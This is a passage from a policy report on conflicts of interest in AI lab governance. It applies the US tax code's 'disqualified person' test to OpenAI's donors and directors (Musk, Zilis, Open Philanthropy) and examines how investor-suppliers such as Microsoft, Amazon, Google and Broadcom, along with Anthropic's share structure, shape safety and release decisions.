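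Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence that it did. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues more broadly that the leading AI companies all resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. The two formal delays are a small piece of evidence against that, and would be stronger evidence if OpenAI revealed what they had cost.

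On the full board, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the other nine directors to replace a PBC director. They have a much larger share of the votes on the SSC, but if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members, directors who sit on both boards could outvote them. Requiring a majority of the SSC's members to stay off the PBC's board would make the committee more independent while leaving most of the overlap between the two boards in place.

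Some critics think directors like these already have too much power. The legal scholar Jesse Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, objects that mission directors may own little or no stock, don't answer to investors and may not help humanity either. He compares them to the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, who chose their own successors and could protect its social mission at any cost to its owner, Unilever. A director with no stake in the company has less reason to release a dangerous model, but also loses nothing by blocking a safe and useful one. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can at least act if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, though only the most serious failures are likely to end up in court.

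## Donors to OpenAI: Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. Another early donor, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave $30 million in an arrangement that put its executive director on OpenAI's board. The tax test would have counted Musk as an insider for years, but it may never have counted Open Philanthropy.

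### Musk's share of the gifts

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and he and Altman became its co-chairs. His gifts were about $25 million in quarterly donations and $12.7 million for office rent, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, available on FindLaw.

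The nonprofit received $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 through 2020, according to the tax returns summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. A substantial contributor must have given more than 2 percent of that total, or about $2.66 million. Musk gave roughly 29 percent, and his share would still be 19 percent if the IRS left out the rent.

Bloomberg reported that Altman testified to contributing $3.75 million when the nonprofit started. That is 2.8 percent of the five-year total, so he passed the threshold too, by about $1.1 million. The donation didn't affect his status, since he was a director anyway.

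Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity owns the money and can refuse the donor's advice. On a literal reading of section 4958, OpenAI's contributors were these charities, and the section treats charities as having no influence. The IRS would probably reject that reading. Nobody in the lawsuit identified a time when the intermediaries didn't pass on Musk's money as he directed, and in the Fumo case the Tax Court gave weight to money that the senator had raised from other people.

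The 2 percent formula also leaves out money that a donor has promised but not yet paid, which may give the donor more influence than past gifts do. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, mentions a $20 million pledge from 2017 that the donor did not pay until 2018. Until then, the donor could have withheld the $20 million, none of which counted towards the threshold.

Musk had far more to withhold. When OpenAI launched, it said that he had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the other founders made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave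 a similar assurance, but that November he wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit structure. Musk's threat clearly affected what the other founders told him, but it had less effect on what they wanted to do.

Musk's donations also did not give him control of OpenAI. The founders considered giving him a majority stake in the for-profit and four seats on a 12-member board, but the other founders raised concerns and the plan did not go ahead.

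### When Musk stopped being an insider

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. Under the five-year lookback period, his seat alone kept him a disqualified person until February 2023.

Musk's gifts counted for longer, through 2024, because he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 14 September 2020 and a gift counts in the tax year when the charity receives it and in the next four. OpenAI's nonprofit received only $7.7 million from 2020 through 2024, which made the threshold for 2024 about $154,000. Musk had paid just under $10 million in rent after leaving the board, or roughly $320,000 a month, so a single month's rent in 2020 was enough to qualify him.

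These dates assume that the "current" tax year in the regulation means the year of the deal. The IRS could argue for a longer period, because the test covers anyone who had substantial influence at any time in the previous five years. If the IRS measured Musk's gifts at the end of 2024 and then added the five-year lookback period, the gifts could count against him until the end of 2029.

The difference could have mattered in 2025, when Musk made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI. If the nonprofit had sold to him too cheaply, he would have owed the tax only if he was still a disqualified person. On the simpler reading, his board seat had stopped counting in 2023 and his gifts at the end of 2024.

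Musk's role as a founder, which never expires, would have been the remaining evidence of his influence. But by 2025 he was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, xAI, which he had founded in 2023. OpenAI's directors had little reason to defer to him, so having founded the nonprofit ten years earlier would have been weak evidence on its own. The IRS would have needed to show that he had kept influence through other people.

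### Shivon Zilis and the list of relatives

Shivon Zilis was a venture capitalist who also worked for Musk. According to Fortune (2026), she began advising OpenAI in 2016, sat on its board from 2020 to 2023 and often acted as a go-between for Musk and the other founders. California Insider reported that when Musk left the board in 2018, she texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He wanted her to stay close and told her he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI employees to Tesla, his car company.

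Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, while she was a director. She was still keeping his paternity secret in 2022, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). They now have four children, and she told the court that they live together when travelling and when he is in Austin. Brockman testified that the board let her stay because she had called the relationship "platonic", and that he learned the truth later. Zilis testified that the relationship did not affect her conduct as a director, KRDO reported.

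As a voting director, Zilis was automatically a disqualified person, and the lookback period covers her until 2028. A husband would also have been a disqualified person, but the list of relatives on eCFR does not include unmarried partners or the other parent of a person's child.

The family rule puts the twins on the list because they are a director's children, even though as infants they could have no influence over OpenAI. It doesn't extend their status to their father, Elon Musk, who went on to found a rival lab.

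If Musk and Zilis had been married, he would plainly have been a disqualified person when he made his offer in 2025. Because they weren't, the IRS would have to argue, as it did with Fumo, that he exercised influence through someone who worked for him. The evidence for this is much weaker than it was against Fumo, whose employees ran the charity and bought things at his request. Zilis was one of eight voting directors in 2020, and her texts are better evidence that she gave Musk information than that she steered the board's decisions for him. That information could still help a competitor, who might release a model earlier after hearing that OpenAI's next one is nearly ready.

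A longer list of relatives would have helped only if OpenAI had known about the relationship. The board could have asked every director in writing about partners, shared homes and children, which would at least have made the relationship harder to conceal. It could also have addressed the conflict on the basis of her job, since a director who works for a founder with competing businesses has divided loyalties whether or not the two have a family together.

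OpenAI's annual tax return was unlikely to reveal any of this. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the nonprofit answered "no" when asked whether it had done business with a founder, a substantial contributor or a member of their families. That answer may be accurate, because the question concerns transactions, and Zilis could pass on information without one.

The tax did cover what OpenAI paid Zilis. The nonprofit paid her $200,000 in 2020, while its other outside directors received nothing. She had been an adviser for years and may well have earned it, but if the IRS had found the pay excessive, she would have owed tax on the excess.

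### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Open Philanthropy said publicly that it wanted influence over safety at OpenAI. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from this partnership, not from the research the grant funded. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for more work on alignment.

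The $30 million grant was about 23 percent of the contributions OpenAI received from 2016 through 2020, and 11 times the threshold for a substantial contributor. But the regulation excludes any organisation that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so if such an organisation paid the grant, it was not a disqualified person, regardless of the amount or the board seat it obtained. The IRS would have weighed all the facts if an ordinary company or a private individual had paid the same amount for the same seat, and the size of the gift would have counted towards a finding of influence.

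The exclusion doesn't cover the person who holds the board seat. OpenAI's returns for 2017 through 2021 list Karnofsky as a director, so he was automatically a disqualified person, and his lookback period ends in 2026. Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit had paid him $500,000 for a policy report worth $200,000. He would have had to return the $300,000 excess and pay $75,000 in tax. If OpenAI had instead paid the same sum to his employer, and the employer was a 501(c)(3) charity, neither he nor the employer would have owed anything.

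This makes sense for a tax on private enrichment, but much less for safety decisions. A lab that copied the rule would list Karnofsky but not the organisation that employed him, set his priorities and decided whether to renew the grant.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Karnofsky, one of the two directors responsible for overseeing safety, therefore shared a home with the person running much of the safety research. If that research was going badly, he might have heard about it sooner than other directors, but he might also have found it harder to say so.

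The tax test covers none of these ties, because housemates, advisers and fiancées aren't on its list of relatives. Marrying Karnofsky would have made Daniela Amodei a disqualified person, but not her brother Dario, because the list leaves out a spouse's siblings. It does include a sibling's spouse, so if Dario had been the disqualified person, Karnofsky would have counted as his sister's husband. Karnofsky later took a job at Anthropic, which the Amodeis co-founded.

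### What the court decided about Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked for as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, and the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring. He said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

It was unclear whether a donor could bring such a case. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert. OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to enforce the terms of his gifts, partly because he had made them through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 and left for trial whether Musk had attached any conditions to the gifts.

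On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the statute of limitations barred both claims before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

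Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and he filed in August 2024. The jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He said he would appeal.

Musk lost the case, but it gave him influence over OpenAI that the tax test doesn't measure. Eight years after leaving the board, with no vote or money to withhold, he could still put its chief executive's job at risk by suing.

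### Whether a donor's influence is a conflict

A donor's influence is a conflict only if the donor also has a competing interest. Musk had one even while he was a director, because Tesla and his brain-implant company, Neuralink, wanted the same researchers as OpenAI. He helped recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla, and he told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with approaching OpenAI's staff. Losing researchers can weaken a lab's safety work, but OpenAI paid Tesla nothing, so there was no excess benefit to tax.

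Since 2023 Musk has also had a rival lab, xAI, that would benefit if a court restricted OpenAI. OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undercut a competitor, though that motive wouldn't make his complaint wrong. Musk conceded in court that operating as a for-profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI has the same problem.

Open Philanthropy's position was different, and there is a good case that donors like it were a useful check. A donor to a nonprofit has no shares that lose value when a model is late. Karnofsky received no pay from OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy, his employer, had put him on the board to promote safety. If a conflict rule had made him stand aside because of Open Philanthropy's large donation, OpenAI would have lost one of the two directors assigned to safety. A lab should therefore record a donor's influence without assuming that it is harmful.

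Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, and that OpenAI gave up the board seat in exchange for Open Philanthropy's endorsement. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule from 2017 through 2019, it supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's contributions in those years, so the grant mattered more than it seemed to next to Musk's $1 billion commitment, most of which never came from him. Hoffman's point about endorsement is stronger, because a funder that has publicly vouched for a lab may be slow to criticise it.

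Open Philanthropy also had loyalties to its other grantees. It hoped to strengthen OpenAI's connections with outside groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre it also funded. If Karnofsky recommended work with one of his employer's grantees, the other directors would have needed to know about the grant. Such a conflict is minor and easy to disclose, and his recusal would have caused little disruption.

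Any check the donors provided didn't last. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees there. Contributions to the nonprofit fell from $33.6 million that year to $3,066 in 2021. The formula for a substantial contributor still counted only gifts, so by the end of 2024 a donor could pass the threshold by giving $155,000 to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, while the billions that Microsoft had invested in the subsidiary didn't count.

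## Investors that also supply computing: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom each sell or lease computing to a lab they also finance. By late 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. The money did not count as a gift and gave Microsoft no vote on the nonprofit's board. Amazon, Google and Broadcom are in a similar position at Anthropic.

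A company that both invests in a lab and supplies its computing can influence the lab without voting. Suppose a lab rents all its computers from one cloud company for $10 billion a year. The cloud company has promised to invest another $6 billion in three equal stages, each due when the lab's revenue reaches a target. It also sells the lab's models to its own customers and keeps part of the price. The lab's evaluators then find a fault in a new model and ask for three months to repair it. The delay would make the lab miss its next target, so $2 billion might not arrive, while $2.5 billion of rent would still fall due. The lab's chief executive would therefore have a reason to refuse the delay even if the cloud company never asked for that.

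### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's directors gave Microsoft minutes' notice when they fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned, and saying that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Within five days of the firing, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

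Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Few other companies could have hired 700 people at once, and Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. Still, it had no warning of Sam Altman's dismissal and couldn't prevent it.

Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat on the OpenAI nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI, and said the new board had made significant progress. Microsoft lost a source of information but kept its contracts with OpenAI.

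After OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the PBC, slightly more than the nonprofit did. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The Azure commitment is about a third of the $730 billion in computing contracts that AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how easily either side could end them.

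OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent. Under terms the companies announced in April 2026, these payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap. If a delayed model cost OpenAI $10 billion in sales, Microsoft would receive $2 billion less that year at that rate. But if OpenAI still reached the cap by the end of 2030, Microsoft would receive the same total, only later. The companies haven't published the cap, so it is hard to estimate how much Microsoft would lose from a delay.

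Under the earlier terms, the payments would have ended once a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft therefore had a financial reason to dispute such a finding. The April terms removed that reason by making the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

Microsoft has also released an OpenAI model without waiting for a safety review. The two companies had a joint board to review the most capable models before deployment. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version of it and that the board had not reviewed them. Microsoft could run the model itself, so it didn't have to press OpenAI for an early release.

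### Anthropic's terms with its suppliers

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale gives much more detail about its suppliers' terms than OpenAI has published. According to the filing, strategic partners' non-voting Class N shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares, and generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders keep most of the ordinary votes through a single special share.

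Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November 2026, along with a private placement of shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares. At the offering price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. If a delayed model took 5 percent off the share price, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on paper and Google about $7 billion.

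Google has also agreed to provide more funding. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion through December 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain computing contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts the figure at $30 billion. Google can defer the money tied to revenue if Anthropic misses a target. The amount available also falls by up to $10 billion because Google bought shares alongside the public offering.

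This is the closest link in the filing between a safety decision and a supplier's money. If Anthropic held back a model and its revenue fell below a target, Google could postpone a payment without taking a position on the model's safety. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, so it may be able to delay a model and still meet them. But it redacted the targets in the public contracts, so outsiders cannot judge how long a delay it could absorb.

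Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further funding, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity rather than revenue under their commercial agreements. A delay in releasing one finished model might not affect these milestones, but a long pause in training could, because Anthropic would have less use for new capacity.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that can convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent and give it shares worth another $128 billion at the offering price. A 12 percent ownership cap has prevented this. Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to for the offering. Its reported stake of 14.6 percent is already above 12 percent, presumably because the contract calculates ownership differently. Google has a similar cap of 14.99 percent.

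These caps limit how much of Anthropic each company owns, but they have little effect on how much Anthropic depends on that company. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google from April 2026 to July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. If Anthropic spread these payments evenly, it would owe the two companies about $14 billion during a six-month delay, compared with its revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

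Anthropic would keep earning money from its existing models during a delay, so it wouldn't have to find the whole $14 billion elsewhere. The suppliers have less reason to hurry a release because Anthropic owes them the minimum payments even if the release is delayed, so the financial pressure falls mainly on Anthropic's own executives.

Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases equipment to Anthropic. It has agreed to let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, the notes could cover about a third of a five-year lease and could convert into Anthropic shares. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt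 each quarter. If Anthropic paid $10 billion of rent in notes, the debt would grow by about $930 million in a year at the lower rate and $1.4 billion at the higher one.

Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and limit how much of that rent it could pay with the notes. A lab that risked missing a payment would have a strong reason to release a profitable model, even if Broadcom's executives knew nothing about the model and wanted it to be safe.

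The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's products to many of its customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that they bill the customers, collect the payments and pass the money on after taking a fee. These sales made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg notes that the company calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

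### Applying the tax factors

Section 4958 doesn't apply to Anthropic, so its factors can serve only as a model for assessing Amazon, Google and Broadcom. The factors could apply to Microsoft, but the IRS would have to show that Microsoft had substantial influence over the OpenAI Foundation, not just over OpenAI's for-profit company. None of the four is automatically a disqualified person, since none has a vote on the governing body or ultimate responsibility for running the lab.

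None of them founded either lab, so the first of the Treasury's seven factors doesn't apply. Their investments don't make them substantial contributors either, because only gifts count.

The factor about pay from revenue that a person controls fits the cloud companies better. Amazon runs the marketplace through which many customers buy Anthropic's model Claude, and it collects a fee that rises with those sales. But the factor requires the person's pay to come primarily from that revenue, and Amazon may earn more from renting computers to Anthropic than from these fees. Microsoft's revenue share fits less well because it covers sales that OpenAI largely controls.

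Authority over a substantial portion of the budget is harder to show. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, about 55 percent of its revenue. The suppliers received much of that money, but Anthropic's executives decided to spend it. In the Fumo case, the senator controlled the charity's spending through officers who also worked for him. Nothing suggests that the executives who sign Anthropic's computing contracts work for Amazon or Google.

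A better argument is that a cloud company manages a distinct part of the lab's activities. The three cloud marketplaces together bring in 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and each cloud company bills and collects from the customers in its own marketplace. If one of them accounted for half of these sales, it would handle 22 percent of Anthropic's revenue, more than the 15 percent safe harbour that a commenter once proposed to the IRS. The company could answer that it manages a sales channel, while Anthropic still designs the product.

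The last two factors extend the test from one insider to others, so they would matter only if the IRS had already found that a supplier was a disqualified person. One covers people with a controlling interest in a disqualified company, and could apply to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. The other covers organisations without shares, so it does not apply to the four suppliers, which all have shares.

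The suppliers could argue that they take no part in management decisions affecting the whole lab, which is one of the facts that count against a finding of influence. But they couldn't rely on the provision for professional advisers, because they supply the computers and profit from the lab's growth.

The IRS's best case against Microsoft would rely on a fact outside the list. Judge Lauber thought the clearest sign that Fumo could influence the charity was that he had done so. Microsoft's offer of jobs in November 2023 helped reverse the nonprofit directors' most important decision. If that shows substantial influence, the five-year lookback would cover deals until November 2028, including the Azure commitment of October 2025.

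Suppose OpenAI pays 2 percent more than the market price on the full $250 billion. If the Foundation controls the PBC for tax purposes and Microsoft is a disqualified person, Microsoft would receive an excess benefit of $5 billion and owe $1.25 billion in tax. The exemption for a first contract wouldn't help, because Microsoft had been doing business with OpenAI for years. But if the price is fair, no tax is due, no matter how much the contract adds to the pressure to release models.

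### The bingo operator and the hospital manager

Microsoft partly resembles the outside companies in two of the Treasury's examples. Like the bingo operator in one of them, it supplies equipment on which the organisation's income depends and receives part of that income.

Microsoft's role differs from that of the bingo company, which runs the games while the charity provides little more than the hall. OpenAI builds its own models, sets their prices and employs the people who improve them. Microsoft is more like the owner of the hall, although it also owns a quarter of OpenAI, which has committed to renting its computing for a very long time. The bingo company is a closer comparison for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure, because Microsoft runs that service itself.

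The other example is the company that manages a charity's only hospital. The OpenAI Foundation also has most of its wealth in one business, and its charitable purpose depends on how that business behaves. Again, the difference is that OpenAI's own executives run the business and decide what to train and when to release it.

That difference nearly disappeared in November 2023. If 700 employees had moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would have run much of the work that the nonprofit's purpose depended on, and the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with few staff. A functional test based on who runs the work today would miss a supplier that could take it over within a week.

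### Ownership and dependence

No factor covers ownership of the lab itself, because a charity has no owners. The 35 percent rule covers companies that insiders own. It would count Helion as an insider if OpenAI's insiders owned enough of it, but it does not count Microsoft for owning 27 percent of the PBC. A lab that copied the tax test unchanged could therefore fail to count its largest shareholder as an insider.

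The regulation doesn't list dependence on a supplier as a factor either, though charities can depend on suppliers too. A food bank may rent the only suitable warehouse in town, and its landlord could influence it by threatening not to renew the lease. The list is open-ended, so the IRS could treat that threat as a relevant fact, but the regulation has no example like it. Most charities can probably find another landlord, whereas few companies can supply computing on the scale a frontier lab needs.

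Securities disclosure has a similar gap. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) observes that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting securities. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so the sections meant to identify related parties omit the company's largest relationships. The prospectus describes the contracts elsewhere, but if Anthropic took its list of insiders from the related-party sections, it would leave out two companies that together own 28 percent of it.

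### The UK test of material influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has applied a different functional test to these companies. It can review a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained enough control over another. The lowest level that qualifies is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy. The higher levels are de facto control, which means determining that policy in practice, and a controlling interest.

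Commercial arrangements can be evidence of material influence, as can shares and board seats. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a company so dependent on a lender that the lender could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company followed a particular policy. The tax factors don't cover this kind of dependence.

In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of influence. It did not find that Microsoft had gone on to control OpenAI's commercial policy, so it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The inquiry took about 15 months, during which OpenAI became less reliant on Microsoft for computing.

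The CMA reached a different result on Google and Anthropic in November 2024, deciding that Google had not acquired material influence. Two months earlier, it closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had influence. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply didn't meet the alternative threshold, so the CMA lacked jurisdiction either way. The Amazon decision is sometimes mistaken for a finding that Amazon had no influence.

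Both Anthropic decisions came before the largest contracts. Google has put about $33 billion into Anthropic, most of it since the CMA's decision, and Google can defer funding if revenue is too low. The CMA might still find no material influence, but its 2024 decision is weak evidence of how it would judge the 2026 terms. A lab that used a functional test would have to repeat it after each major contract.

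In February 2024 Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was looking for evidence that the cloud companies had required computing purchases, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). FTC staff examined the contracts and reported in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The investors also had rights to a share of revenue, certain rights of consultation and control, and some forms of exclusivity.

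Consultation rights can matter for safety decisions even without a veto. A company that hears of a decision before it is final can object, offer more computing or remind the lab of the next payment. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, from which a competitor could learn how close the lab was to its next release. The staff report covered competition, not safety, and didn't say whether any of this was illegal. But it is better evidence of influence than the size of a stake, because it describes what the investors had a contractual right to do.

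### What suppliers lose when a model causes harm

A supplier also has reasons to want a lab to be careful. If Claude caused a serious accident, Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares, and their cloud customers might be among the victims. In a separate $63 billion financing of chips for Anthropic, Broadcom has promised to support the equipment's residual value, which is what it is worth when the lease ends. The guarantee matches the part of the debt with first claim on the assets, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). If a safety failure ruined Anthropic and reduced demand for the chips, Broadcom could have to pay.

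Amazon's conduct supports this argument. In June 2026, US officials imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Semafor reports that Anthropic had dismissed White House concerns that people could get around the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government acted (The Information, *Why Andy Jassy Sounded the Anthropic Alarm*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) called Amazon the trigger for the action.

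Jassy spoke up even though Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon also sells its own Nova models and could gain customers if a competitor's product became unavailable. That gain was probably small compared with its stake, so real concern about the model is the more likely explanation. Either way, a shareholder without a vote seems to have affected whether Anthropic could sell a model, and it did so through the government instead of the board.

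A supplier's interest in safety is limited, however, by how much it can lose. If an accident caused $1 trillion of damage, Amazon could lose the value of its stake, some cloud business and whatever a court ordered it to pay, and the public would bear the rest. Amazon would therefore have less reason than the public to prevent the accident, even if its executives assessed the danger correctly.

### Several suppliers instead of one

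When a lab has several suppliers, each has less power to dictate to it. Anthropic buys computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, so it could turn to the rest if one made unreasonable demands. Its long contracts also help. Anthropic can end its agreements with these three only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. If the suppliers are bound as firmly, none of them could lawfully cut off Anthropic's computing because it had delayed a model.

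Anthropic has less protection in its contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's company SpaceX. The contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could then withdraw a large amount of computing from Anthropic, a competitor, though SpaceXAI has a strong reason not to because it would lose a very large customer.

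Suppliers also differ in how much they need Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts the yearly value of each contract at about 39 percent of the supplier's total revenue for Broadcom, 4 percent for Alphabet and 1.5 percent for Amazon. Losing Anthropic as a customer would therefore be hard for Broadcom, while Amazon could replace the income more easily. But Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic, and a fall in Anthropic's value could cost it more than a year of the minimum payments.

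Competition among suppliers does less to protect a decision to slow down. Google and Amazon may disagree about whose chips Anthropic should use, but both gain as suppliers and shareholders when it trains larger models and sells more of them. If Anthropic wanted to pause training for a year, changing suppliers wouldn't remove the minimum payments or the revenue targets. Google does have one reason to favor a pause, since its Gemini models might win customers while new Claude models were delayed.

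Changing Google's contracts with Anthropic would be more effective than recusal, the usual remedy for a conflict. Google has no vote to abstain from, and its influence comes from contracts that apply whether or not its executives discuss a model with Anthropic. Google could agree, for example, to extend a revenue deadline by three months whenever a safety decision delays a major model by that long. It would reasonably want proof that safety was the real reason, since a lab with disappointing sales could otherwise call any late product a safety delay.

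## Anthropic's founders, trustees and family ties

Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic but cannot vote on its directors. Seven co-founders and four trustees effectively choose the board, and only two of those 11 people sit on it. The "disqualified person" tax test doesn't bind Anthropic, so this report uses it only as a model for deciding who counts as an insider.

### Who elects the directors

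Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its October filing set out five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), from the day before Anthropic set the price, kept the same structure.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
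| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' 50.1 percent is enough to win all three. According to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills the other four, one of which needs an additional approval. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally couldn't change the result of any shareholder vote.

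The founders hold their special share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, the share follows the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile buyer.

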